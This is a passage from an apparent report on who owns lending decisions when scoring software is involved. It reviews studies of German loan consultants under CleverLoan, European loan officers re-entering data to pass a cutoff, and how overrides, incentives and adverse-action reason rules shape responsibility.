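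The 100 largest lenders varied considerably in strictness, even for applicants who looked alike in the data. Bhutta and colleagues also compared 48 lenders whose government-backed loans they could follow after closing. Borrowers at the stricter lenders fell 60 days behind less often, and differences in credit scores, debts and down payments did not fully explain why. Lenders' extra rules therefore seem to catch some real risk, a more favourable result for human institutions than Straka's. But this result concerns company policy and does not show whether individual underwriters have become better judges.

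The study's main purpose was to look for racial discrimination. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. Most of the gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for the recommendation, credit scores, debts and other recorded factors, leaving about two percentage points. A comparable study of lending in the early 1990s had found an unexplained gap of about eight points. Bhutta and colleagues think risk factors missing from their data explain at least part of the remaining gap.

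But Black applicants were still more likely than similar White applicants to be refused after an "accept" recommendation, and less likely to be approved after an unfavourable one. Lenders often attributed these extra refusals to incomplete applications or unverified information, particularly for Hispanic and Asian applicants. In a separate survey of mortgage borrowers, Black borrowers were nearly ten percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of delays. Collecting that paperwork is largely the loan officer's job, so an applicant who gets less help with it may be refused even after the program has accepted the application.

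## German loan advisers who deliver decisions they cannot change

In 2017, software took over decisions on consumer loans of up to about $100,000 at a large German bank. The bank's loan consultants still met customers, entered their data and told them the result, but they could no longer approve a borrower after an unfavourable recommendation, as a US mortgage underwriter can if she is willing to defend the loan in writing. *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) examines how this affected the consultants' view of their profession.

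The bank wanted to remain anonymous, so the researchers call it Main Finance, its vendor AI Provider and the software CleverLoan. Between January and December 2019 they interviewed 64 people: 39 loan consultants, 14 managers at the bank and 11 people at the vendor. They also visited sites, sat in on meetings and read internal reports. They asked the consultants how their work had changed, what they had gained or lost by it, and how they now saw their job. These questions were about professional identity, and the evidence on responsibility comes from what consultants volunteered in their answers.

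### From a recommendation to a decision

Main Finance, a group of about 900 institutions with some 135,000 employees, has worked with the vendor since 2001. The vendor first supplied a tool that used set criteria to make recommendations, which consultants could change or ignore. The 2017 version of CleverLoan approves or refuses the loan and sets its terms, and the consultant cannot change the decision or the terms.

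Main Finance made the change partly because online banks were lending more cheaply and processing applications in days, while it took weeks. Too many of its small loans were also defaulting, which it blamed on consultants' inconsistent and subjective judgements. It was short of qualified consultants but had more counter and reception staff than it needed, and it preferred to keep them. If software made the decision, counter staff could do the rest of the consultants' job. Strich and colleagues report that defaults fell and profits rose afterwards, but they give no figures.

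CleverLoan uses details such as age, marital status, income, assets and place of residence, along with account balances and records from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. Only a few people at the vendor know how it combines this information; the bank's consultants and managers don't.

The criteria also change. After many refugees arrived in 2015, repayment data indicated that people who had recently moved to Germany were more likely to default, and CleverLoan began refusing anyone who had lived there for less than six months. The paper describes the software as adjusting its own criteria, but the vendor's management board had to approve this change. A consultant who turned away a recent arrival was therefore announcing a rule that identifiable people at another company had approved.

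### One customer before and after

Strich and colleagues illustrate the change with a customer called Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house. He has banked with Main Finance for years and also knows his consultant, Sarah, outside work.

Before CleverLoan, Tim explains his plans in Sarah's office and she decides to lend him the money. Two weeks later he brings his documents, and she notices that his account is sometimes overdrawn and that he still owes money to another bank. She approves the loan anyway because of their relationship, and sets the terms. Another department verifies the information. Tim signs a week later and receives the money five days after that.

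Sarah enters Tim's details into CleverLoan at their first meeting and clicks a button. Within minutes, the screen shows a refusal and a guideline for explaining it. Tim's debts are too high, so she advises him to pay off his existing loans and apply again. Tim offers to pay a higher interest rate, but Sarah cannot accept because she cannot change the result.

The earlier decision was fully Sarah's. She had weighed the evidence, could have refused, and could have told a manager why she didn't. But she overlooked the overdrafts because she knew Tim, and might have refused a stranger with the same finances. The software removed both her favouritism and her authority to decide. She can now truthfully say that the refusal is not her decision, but she can explain it only by repeating the guideline and cannot tell Tim how much debt would have been acceptable.

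### Consultants who used to decide

Consultants who had worked in lending before CleverLoan mostly saw it as a threat. Their job had required special training and given them considerable freedom. Some said they had been "creative artists" or "problem solvers", and one had felt like a mayor or pastor whom people could always go to for advice. Now, one said, "I just enter the data", which anyone could do. Counter staff were doing this work after a short training course, and the experienced consultants felt they had lost standing.

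Many consultants turned to parts of the job that the software had left to them. CleverLoan notified them when a customer had applied for a loan elsewhere, so they could phone and offer to combine the customer's debts at Main Finance. They also used the time they saved on loan decisions to sell more savings plans and other products. Strich and colleagues interpret this as a way of protecting a professional identity, which is plausible, although the bank also wanted consultants to sell more and the software prompted them to do so. These consultants had found other work they could be good at, but they had not regained any say over refusals.

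Experienced consultants also insisted they were better than their new colleagues. One said newcomers couldn't explain a refusal because they didn't know what the system evaluated. But the vendor had not shown him the criteria either. He may have worked some of them out from years of lending, or he may have been claiming an understanding he no longer had.

### Turning one year into two

Some experienced consultants entered false data. They tested how CleverLoan responded to different entries, then changed small details to turn a likely refusal into an approval. One explained that a customer who had lived in Germany for less than a year would get a "red decision", but that if he changed one year to two, the result might turn green because the system did not necessarily verify that item. He put the threshold at a year, but the researchers put it at six months. The rule may have changed, or he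 may have been guessing from results.

This is ownership in conduct, since the consultant disagreed with a refusal and acted to reverse it, but it is a poor kind for everyone except the customer he helped. An underwriter who overrides a recommendation leaves a written case that a reviewer can question. This consultant left a record in which the software appeared to have approved the loan on accurate data, so he exercised judgement without being accountable for it. One consultant said he did it when a customer seemed "nice", and perhaps subconsciously to get back some of his former power. That restores the favouritism the bank had blamed for its losses, and an equally creditworthy recent arrival whom the consultant did not like would still be refused.

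The vendor noticed this manipulation and introduced software that looks for suspicious patterns, such as a consultant changing the data after a refusal. Its former chief executive told the researchers that some of these changes only correct typing errors, and that the vendor tolerates deliberate ones "to a certain degree". It usually does nothing about a single consultant but responds when manipulation is concentrated in one branch, where it can contact the management directly.

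He also said that if a consultant deliberately manipulates the data, Main Finance, not the vendor, is liable for its employee's misconduct and bears the financial loss. This is the vendor's account of its own liability, and he did not say what happens when the data are accurate but the vendor's criteria are wrong. The arrangement leaves the bank to cover losses from its consultants' attempts to get around rules that the bank cannot inspect.

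Strich and colleagues do not report how many consultants did this. Measuring how common it was would require bank records that preserve each successive entry.

### Newcomers who "can't actually make mistakes"

The other group had little or no lending experience. Some had moved from the service counter, where they had greeted customers and filled in transfer forms, and others were new to the bank. For them CleverLoan meant a better job. They had the same job description as the experienced consultants and did the same tasks, but saw themselves as consultants who accompany a customer through the process and were content to follow the guidelines.

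One former service employee said that the system had taken over the decision, "and thus you can't actually make mistakes". She could still enter a wrong income or give a customer bad advice about his debts, so her claim applies only to the decision itself, where a mistake would not count as hers. CleverLoan could still refuse a customer who would have repaid, and Strich and colleagues point out that staff without lending expertise are poorly placed to notice such errors.

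When a refused customer objected, newcomers referred him to the system, a practice the researchers call *responsibility transfer*. One new consultant liked being able to show the customer the refusal, because then "there's no further discussion" and she didn't have to become personally involved. She felt relieved of having to defend or reconsider the reasons for a decision, whereas Sarah would have had to do one or the other if a customer had argued with her in the past.

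The newcomer was accurate in saying that the decision was not hers. She had no authority over the result, did not know the criteria and could not send the file to anyone who might reconsider it. By contrast, P8, the recruiter who let a bot choose whom to interview, called herself "the responsible one", though nothing indicates that she checked whom it turned away. The newcomer can still be criticised for being glad that the discussion was over, because a customer's objection might have revealed that she had entered something incorrectly.

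Her relief also depended on the customer accepting the printed explanation. Another newcomer sometimes struggled because the decision was based on a hidden score, and said "I can't convincingly explain" why a loan was impossible. The vendor offered live chat and video calls, which newcomers liked partly because they could ask questions without looking ignorant in front of colleagues. The paper does not describe the vendor's staff reconsidering a refusal in these chats.

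### Lost authority, hidden criteria and experience

Three things could explain how the consultants felt: they could not change the decision, they could not see how CleverLoan reached it, and some had done the job before while others had not. The study provides some evidence on the role of experience, since consultants with and without it used the same software under the same rules but reacted in opposite ways. Being powerless and uninformed therefore does not by itself make people feel diminished.

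But the effect of experience can't be separated from the effect of losing authority, because only the experienced consultants had any to lose. The newcomers had gained a more prestigious job at the same time. The researchers do not describe anyone who had the expertise without the loss, such as a consultant trained in lending at a different bank, where software had always made the decisions. They also identified the two groups by noticing opposite opinions in the interviews and then looking for what separated the people who held them. That is a sensible way to explore a new subject, but it leaves the explanation untested on anyone else. The researchers also do not report how many of the 39 consultants were in each group.

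The study's design cannot separate the effect of lost authority from the effect of opacity, because every consultant experienced both. The bank could have separated them by showing the criteria to consultants in some branches without letting them overrule the result, and letting consultants in other branches overrule it without seeing the criteria. The only clue is what the consultants complained about. The experienced consultants quoted in the paper mostly minded that they could no longer decide, while the newcomer who struggled to explain refusals minded not knowing the reasons. This only suggests that lost authority hurts people's pride in their work and that opacity hurts them when they have to face the customer.

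The interviews also took place about two years after the change, so consultants described their former work from memory, and someone who resents a new system may remember the old one fondly. Strich and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one company at a single point in time, and that German labour law may have shaped the result because it often prevents employers from dismissing or downgrading staff whose tasks technology takes over. Consultants without that protection might have worried more about losing their jobs than about their identity.

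People may feel more responsible for an error when their teammate is an AI than when it is a human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four vignette experiments in which a two-member team made an error in bank loan work. In most versions the error was harmful, such as discriminating against applicants, and participants were not told whose fault it was. In the first experiment, 302 participants imagined being on the team. Those with an AI teammate rated their own responsibility at 48 on a 100-point scale, compared with 41 for those with a human teammate. The difference was about ten points in the two later experiments that also measured participants' own responsibility. The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, and participants faced no consequences for accepting responsibility for an imagined mistake.

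These results can be reconciled with the German case. Participants considered the AI less autonomous than a person, and Nyilasy and colleagues argue that responsibility therefore shifted to the human, who could have questioned the output. At Main Finance, the consultants could not change CleverLoan's decisions. If people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to act otherwise, participants with an AI teammate should accept more of it and CleverLoan consultants less.

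### Banks where a yellow light calls a person

The CleverLoan interviews describe a system as it was in 2019, before generative AI and before the European Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment on automated credit scoring. They also don't describe German banks in general. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, found that staff in German consumer lending still had considerable influence, at least over unusual cases.

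Their team, based mainly at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, began with published sources and a roundtable of 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research and consumer groups. The researchers then held 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten worked for lenders, in roles from management to auditing, and the others included debt counsellors, lawyers and representatives of SCHUFA and BaFin, the German financial regulator. The researchers used these accounts to map who and what contributes to a lending decision, and revised the map after each round. The fieldwork ran from May to September 2024, according to HIIG's project page, *Human in the loop*.

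The study covers consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The experts described software that combines the bank's data on the applicant with an external credit score and shows the result as a green, yellow or red light. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means she should refuse it. Yellow means the software has no clear answer, so a risk analyst reviews the file and can decide largely independently of the recommendation. Interviewees said these systems followed fixed rules set by management and did not use machine learning.

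HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary of the project, explains that front-desk staff have no authority to decide when the result is clear, except for individual special solutions. For most red lights, then, the adviser's position is similar to Sarah's. A credit risk expert told the researchers that "people make the decisions", which is a fair description of yellow cases but less so of the others.

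The advisers were proudest of those special solutions. One described a mortgage for parents on parental leave that he had not thought possible until a colleague told him to process it manually. Another had a customer who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension began. The money would easily cover the gap, but the software treated him as having no income. Neither adviser falsified anything or needed to turn one year into two, because they had a legitimate way around the software.

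Discretion could also harm applicants. One adviser complained that his credit department would turn down a sound business because another firm in its sector had once defaulted. A financial researcher had heard a lender say it would refuse a consumer loan if an employee had a bad feeling, even when everything looked good. That employee fully owns the refusal, but the applicant may be no more likely to learn the reason than a CleverLoan customer.

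Legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price had already listed nine roles that people play in automated decisions, among them correcting errors, helping others use the system and simply taking the blame. Züger and colleagues add a *special case handling role*, for someone who can recognise that a case does not fit the software and has a mandate to treat it differently. They also widen the existing *resilience role*, in which a person takes over when a system breaks down, to include the yellow light, when the software is working properly but hands over a case because its result is uncertain. These additions are useful because they locate responsibility at a particular moment. For example, an adviser who notices the severance pay and ignores it has failed to do part of her job.

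### What staff would need before taking the blame

Züger and colleagues argue that people should not have to accept liability unless they can meaningfully influence the outcome. They identify seven factors that affect advisers and analysts directly: contact with the applicant, freedom to decide, understanding of the scoring system, incentives, the bank's attitude to errors, experience, and the staff's view of their own profession. Seven more concern the technology, including the quality of the data, whether the input screen can record unusual circumstances, and whether the system can escalate a doubtful case. The list comes from expert accounts, and the researchers did not measure how much any factor improves decisions. They describe some findings as tentative.

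A CleverLoan consultant met the customer, and an experienced one knew the business, but she had no freedom to decide, couldn't see the criteria and had no field for additional information. It would be fair to hold her responsible for entering Tim's details correctly and for telling him honestly what she did and didn't know. Responsibility for the refusal belonged with the vendor, which set the criteria, and with the bank managers who agreed to lend by criteria they couldn't see.

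Letting advisers change decisions would not be enough if they did not understand the system. Züger and colleagues found that staff who worked closely with the rule-based systems sometimes called them AI and overestimated what they could do. Someone who believes that the software has learned from millions of borrowers will hesitate to contradict it, even if it is applying a rule that her own management wrote. HIIG adds that no individual or institution had a complete overview of the process. The researchers suggest making one person responsible for overseeing it and keeping colleagues informed. That seems more practical than expecting every adviser to study the system, although this person would also need access to the vendor's part of it.

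The bank's attitude to errors matters because a formal right to depart from the recommendation can be too risky to use. If the bank punishes a single bad loan severely, an analyst may look at a case for longer but be less willing to use that right, much like a US underwriter faced with a "caution".

An experiment by the European Commission's research centre suggests that people may not oversee an AI well even when they have the authority to decide and can see its criteria. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in summer 2023, half of them from banking. The bankers made 12 choices between two real people to lend to, and received whatever one of their chosen borrowers had paid back. Some had no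 advice, while others saw grades from either an AI that ignored gender and nationality or a second AI that used both to favour men and Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the grade, and the instructions warned that relying on the second AI might lead to discrimination.

Participants in both professions followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without advice, they had somewhat favoured women. With the discriminatory AI, they favoured men and began to disfavour Italian applicants. They often departed from the recommendations, although most would have earned more by accepting them all, so they were not simply obeying. They could see what the software was doing and could overrule it, but they overruled it partly to suit their own preferences.

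In follow-up interviews, the 13 volunteers saw their role as representing their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and for feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. The first request fits poorly with ownership, since a person who overrides only when a guideline requires it is still applying someone else's rule. But an employer that wants staff to intervene should at least make clear that it will support them when they do.

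The benefit of intervening also depends on what staff know that the software doesn't. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined loan records from a financial technology company that lends to small businesses, where officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more to profits when decisions drew on more soft information, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. According to the study's presentation slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, officers could approve applicants the AI had rejected, which CleverLoan consultants could not do openly. The analysis uses loans approved in 2024, so it cannot show how many of the businesses officers refused would have repaid.

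## Loan officers who re-enter data or override the score

The German consultant got the software to accept a loan by changing one year of residence to two. A US underwriter who approves a borrower after a "caution" recommendation leaves the data unchanged and makes an open, authorised override. A bank can easily count overrides, but an approval based on altered data usually looks like any other.

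### Counting overrides

A lender that uses a cutoff needs two override rates, because staff can depart from the score in two directions:

- approvals below the cutoff ÷ all applications below the cutoff
- refusals above the cutoff ÷ all applications at or above the cutoff

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, of which 200 score below the cutoff and 800 score at or above it. Its staff approve 20 of the 200 and refuse 40 of the 800, so the override rates are 10% and 5%. Together, the 60 overrides make up 6% of all applications. This combined rate can mislead because it doesn't distinguish approvals from refusals. If the staff had instead approved nobody below the cutoff and refused 60 people at or above it, the rate would still be 6%, although every override would have made the outcome harsher.

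Now suppose staff also re-enter data for 30 of the 180 low-scoring applicants they would otherwise have refused, until all 30 pass. The final records contain 170 applications below the cutoff and 830 above it. The combined override rate is still 6%, although staff have changed the result for 90 applicants. At a bank that forbids overrides, the rate would be zero however often staff re-entered data.

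### Five attempts in thirteen minutes

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 consumer loan applications that 5,634 loan officers at a major European bank handled between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using a credit bureau score, personal details such as age, the applicant's history with the bank, and a financial score based on income, costs, assets and debts. If the rating was worse than the cutoff, the system refused the loan. Officers could not overrule a refusal or add soft information, but they could change the entries and request a new rating as often as they liked, and one application went through 69 attempts.

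Officers had a financial reason to try again. Their bonus, which could reach 25% of their salary, depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. Getting an application past the cutoff was worth about 20 times as much to an officer as improving a successful applicant's rating by one step. The bank also ranked its officers at least once a week. Once the customer had signed, another unit took over the loan and the officer was no longer responsible for how it performed.

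On 4 May 2009, one officer entered an application for a loan of €4,000. The cutoff was then 11.

| Time | Borrower's debts | Monthly income | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €23,000 | €1,900 | 12 | System refuses |
| 4:14 pm | €23,000 | €1,950 | 12 | System refuses |
| 4:15 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Passes, but the officer rejects it |
| 4:15 pm | €19,000 | €1,950 | 12 | System refuses |
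| 4:16 pm | €10,000 | €1,950 | 11 | Loan made |

The officer entered three different figures for the borrower's debts in less than two minutes. She may have tried €19,000 hoping that a smaller change would be enough to get the loan approved. Or €19,000 may have been the true figure, and she abandoned it when the system refused the loan again.

A policy change shows that this was more than one officer's habit. The bank accepted ratings of 14 or better until the end of 2008, then tightened the cutoff to 11 because it was worried about the economy, but left the officers' lending targets unchanged. Applications first rated 12 averaged 1.93 attempts when 12 was a pass and 2.76 once it was a fail. Officers made fewer attempts than before on most of the worse ratings, which were now further from the cutoff. About 16% of the applications that failed at the first attempt had passed by the last.

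The attempts clustered just beyond the cutoff, but the first ratings did not bunch on the passing side. This is consistent with officers entering the data normally at first and adjusting them only after a refusal.

### Telling corrections from manipulation

Extra attempts could also be honest, so the clustering alone doesn't prove manipulation. An officer who sees an unexpected refusal has good reason to look for a typing error, but may not bother when the system approves. Even honest officers would then make more corrections below the cutoff than above it, and most of the corrections they kept would help the borrower.

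Later repayments are better evidence of whether officers were correcting mistakes. If they were, the final rating should predict default better than the first one did. Berg and colleagues found that the first rating predicted default and the change in rating added nothing. Among borrowers accepted exactly at the old cutoff of 14, those whose loans had taken more than two attempts had a 12.2% default rate within a year, against 7.1% for those whose loans had taken one or two. At the later cutoff of 11, the figures were 10.1% and 7.8%. The gap almost disappeared two steps inside either cutoff, where officers had no need to change anything. If the gap arose because people with complicated finances need more attempts and default more often, it should have appeared at every rating.

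The entries that officers changed also suggest manipulation. Between attempts, the financial score rose, but the credit bureau score and the customer's history with the bank hardly changed because officers couldn't retype them. Default rates were higher when officers reduced the debts or costs they had entered. Such reductions are easier to invent than extra income, because an officer needs a document to add income but can remove a debt by leaving it out. Default was also more common when officers spent less time on each attempt.

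These tests detect manipulation across thousands of loans. To judge a single file, someone usually has to compare the entries with the borrower's papers, and this bank did so only afterwards, for a random sample. Its official systems kept only the last attempt. The researchers could see the earlier ones because one risk-management system had archived them, which officers generally didn't know. If a bank kept every attempt and asked for a short reason for each change, correcting a mistake would take an officer only a few extra seconds, but anyone who invented a figure would have to explain it under their own name.

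### Credit committees that knew a score was coming

At the European bank, the score could prevent an officer from lending. At BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses, a score was only one more item in the file. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested whether the score made credit committees work less or more.

Each committee included the loan officer who had visited the borrower, the branch manager and one or two specialists. Much of their information was soft. For example, an officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal. If the members could not decide, they could refer the application to a regional manager or send the officer out for more information. Their bonuses depended on the branch's loans regardless of who had approved them, so referring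 a difficult application did not directly reduce their bonuses.

In eight branches over four months, a research assistant randomly assigned each application to one of three groups as the committee began to discuss it. The committee saw no score for applications in the first group and saw the score from the start for those in the second. For those in the third, it made a provisional decision knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards. This third group let the researchers separate the effect of expecting a score from the effect of reading it.

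Without a score, committees spent an average of 4.7 minutes on an application and reached no decision on 11% of applications. When a score was part of the process, they spent about 45 seconds longer, and the share of undecided applications fell by 4.6 percentage points. The extra time went mainly to the applications that took longest. In the group that decided provisionally, about three-quarters of the increase in decisions came before committees saw the score, and they almost never changed those decisions after seeing it.

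The score used only information that was already in the file, so the committees seem to have worked harder because they expected one. Paravisini and Schoar could not establish why. They suggest that members may hesitate to rely on soft information because a bad loan would damage their reputation, and that they can use a score to justify their decision. If so, the committees took on more decisions partly because they expected less blame. Accountability could also explain the effect, since a loan officer may prepare more carefully when her manager, sitting beside her, is about to see a number that might contradict her. Under either explanation, people decide for themselves instead of passing the file upwards.

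The result seems to conflict with Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which recruiters spent less time on each application when their tool was more accurate. But his tool assessed exactly what the recruiters had to decide, which was whether to invite the applicant. BancaMia's committees rarely had to decide simply whether to lend. They rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided without a score, and mostly discussed how much to lend, which the score did not indicate. People may put in less effort when software can make the decision for them, and more when it only gives them information to use in deciding.

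By the third month, committees were deciding as many applications without a score as with one, probably because they had learned to guess the score. The eight branches also had fewer defaults and more profitable loans than similar branches outside the experiment, so the additional decisions do not seem to have been careless.

### A slider for suppliers

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the reverse change, giving more discretion to lenders who already had a score. The lenders were 428 suppliers that sold goods on credit and used Credit2B, a platform whose model predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends how much credit to allow. At the end of November 2018, the platform gave a randomly chosen half of them a slider to raise or lower the recommended amount, and invited them to use it to "incorporate your expertise and private information".

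Many of the suppliers needed Credit2B's report to get credit approved internally. Moving the slider changed the report, so staff could depart from the model without breaking their company's rules. These overrides were authorised, but the platform did not save them, so the researchers inferred them by comparing what customers owed with what the model had recommended. On that measure, departures from the recommendation grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. However, suppliers had never followed the model closely, and the credit they gave differed from the recommendation by 62% on average.

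Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next three months, their customers' payment records and credit scores improved relative to the control group, but only among private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. Where the model had public information, the suppliers' judgement made no detectable difference.

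When several suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks and received more orders. A supplier may sensibly accept a late payer in return for sales, though a bank examiner might call that decision a mistake. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the suppliers' motives for departing from the model. They illustrate the suppliers' private knowledge with notes about customers, including one who had promised that "we will eventually pay you guys". Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

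### Officers who approve what the AI refuses

Chen and colleagues studied a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province. From 2021 to mid-2023, its AI decided every application without loan officers. The company then brought officers back, partly because a new limit on interest rates made it harder for the AI to charge risky borrowers more. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application, then decides and writes down the reasons.

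The AI had advised refusing 61% of the 18,490 approved loans in the sample, or about 11,300. Nobody can calculate what share of the AI's refusals officers overrode, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping rejected applications, so the number that both the AI and the officers refused is unknown. The share would be half if the AI had advised refusing 22,600 applications in total, but only a tenth if it had advised refusing 113,000.

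Officers lent larger sums than the AI recommended, for longer and at lower interest. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the company had followed the AI. But for 43% of the loans, the officer's decision earned less than the AI's would have.

The estimate depends on generous assumptions. Nobody made the AI's loans, so the researchers assumed that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms, and that money the AI would have withheld from one borrower would have gone to others at the average rate. The officers' advantage came mainly from lending more, which is profitable as long as nearly everyone repays. Nearly everyone did, partly because the company can press a borrower's relatives and business associates and because China has no personal bankruptcy, so lending as freely elsewhere might lose money.

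Officers added more profit, by almost half a percentage point of the amount lent, when they had noted in their written reasons that the family would support the borrower. One had written that a borrower's son backed the business and might help to repay. Officers added about one percentage point less when they came from the same place as the borrower.

Chen and colleagues treat an officer's request for documents that the AI had already processed as a sign of *algorithm aversion*, an unwillingness to rely on software even when it performs better. Officers added less to profit on loans where they made these requests, although the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers included all the other factors. But an officer who took the decision seriously would also ask to see a company's accounts before lending to it, so such checking can be a form of ownership even if it earns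 the lender nothing.

### What human judgement adds, and for whom

People usually defend overrides by saying that loan officers have information the software lacks. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, tested part of this by separating loan officers' use of recorded data from their use of everything else. A machine-learning model did substantially better than the officers with the recorded data. An officer who overrides a score because she reads the same figures differently is therefore probably making the decision worse. To improve it, she needs knowledge from outside the recorded data, such as what suppliers know about companies that publish nothing.

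How selectively people intervene also matters. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which too much disagreement with an algorithm made loan decisions worse. General distrust of software did not help, but evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone when the evaluators overrode it mainly where they noticed it contradicting itself.

Some of the European officers who changed data may also have had real knowledge of their customers, but on average their changes did not reflect good judgement. An officer who was sure that a customer was safer than his rating, but had no field to explain why, might have entered lower debts for him instead. If that had been the usual reason, these customers should have repaid at least as well as others with the same final rating, but those accepted at the cutoff after several attempts repaid worse.

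Overrides can also favour people who already have an advantage. An officer's knowledge helps only applicants whom the officer knows or listens to. The lower profit on loans where the officer and borrower come from the same place suggests favouritism, since their shared origins should have given the officer better information. The racial gap that Bhutta and colleagues found among US mortgage applicants with an unfavourable recommendation raises a similar concern, even if unrecorded risk explains part of it. A lender that defends overrides as a way to recognise deserving exceptions should check which applicants receive them.

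### Commission, standing and duty to the borrower

An officer who gets a refused borrower a loan may feel she owes it to him, want the fee, or want to show that her judgement still counts. The evidence is strongest for the fee. In *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a company's experiment with moving loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger and defaults rose by 28%. The experiment shows that pay changes lending decisions, though not that anyone falsified data.

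Every officer at the European bank worked under the same bonus scheme, so the evidence that commission motivated them is less direct. The jump in attempts at the new cutoff could also reflect a sense of duty to borrowers. A borrower with a rating of 12 could get a loan in December 2008 but not in January 2009, and a sympathetic officer might have thought this unfair. The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), makes that explanation less likely. It reports that manipulation was widespread and that officers with poor results manipulated more towards the end of the year, a pattern that pressure to meet targets explains better than sympathy for borrowers does.

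Loan officers at the Chinese lender who had fallen behind on approvals added less to profit, by about 0.7 percentage points of the amount lent. These officers stood to lose their bonuses, but falling behind would also have embarrassed them, because the bank ranked its officers and put a large screen in its meeting room so that they could see their colleagues' progress. Even this pattern therefore does not separate money from professional standing, and the officers may have been worried about either or both.

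Officers' own statements give more direct evidence about standing. One told Chen and colleagues that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". The researchers think some officers may change the AI's recommendations mainly to prove their worth and keep their jobs, though they did not test this. The CleverLoan consultant similarly thought he might be altering data to regain some of his former power.

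In July 2024, the Chinese company began giving equal weight to the number of loans and the number of defaults when it judged officers. After that, officers' shared origins with borrowers no longer had a clear effect on profit, and what officers wrote about family support and business prospects became more valuable. This suggests some of the earlier favouritism was a response to incentives, and officers could use their knowledge better when loan quality counted. But officers who seemed to distrust the AI did more damage than before, perhaps because they now had more at stake and relied even more on themselves. The company changed the rules for everyone at once, so other events in 2024 may have contributed to these results.

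The evidence that officers act out of duty is weaker. Officers describe customers they like, and one of Credit2B's users wrote that they had "developed a rapport with certain clients". The German adviser who found a way to lend to a man living on severance pay was proud of it. These accounts show concern for a customer or satisfaction in solving a problem, but nobody measured how responsible the officers felt. A bank could learn more by studying officers on a fixed salary with no approval targets. If one of them still spent an hour writing a case for the borrower with a score of 612, commission could not be the reason. She might still do it because she enjoys winning an argument with the credit department, so the bank would have to ask her why she did it.

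An officer can also want a loan approved without feeling answerable for what happens next. The officer who lowered a borrower's recorded debts from €23,000 to €10,000 worked hard to reverse a refusal, but under the bank's rules the loan was no longer her concern once it was made. Her effort would have harmed the borrower if he could not afford the repayments.

For the same reason, an officer who takes responsibility for a borrower may let a refusal stand. At the European bank, 84% of the applications that failed at the first attempt still failed at the last. The records don't show whether officers let these refusals stand because they thought the customer should not take on more debt or because the rating was too far from the cutoff to be worth another attempt.

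## Duties to give reasons for a rejection

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1970s law against discrimination in lending, requires US lenders to be able to state their reasons for refusing a borrower. Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. A lender that refuses a consumer has 30 days to send a notice that either gives specific reasons or explains the right to request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

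Most rejected job applicants in the United States have no comparable right to reasons. EU law and a new Colorado law cover both borrowers and job applicants. These duties make an organisation accountable for a rejection, but they may not make the recruiter or credit officer treat the decision as her own.

### How lost points become reasons

Under the regulation, lenders must give the "principal reason(s)" for a refusal. According to a passage quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*, they may not simply cite their internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A letter telling the car-loan borrower only that her score of 612 fell short of 620 would therefore not be enough.

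The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

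Scoring software can supply the reasons for a rejection as *reason codes*, standard statements of the factors that lowered an applicant's score. Suppose a lender scores car-loan applicants on five factors and refuses anyone below 200 points. One applicant gets 180.

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of past loans | 50 | 55 | 85 |
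| Share of card limits in use | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 40 | 38 |
| Time at current address | 45 | 32 | 32 |
| Age of the car | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 180 | 202 | 235 |

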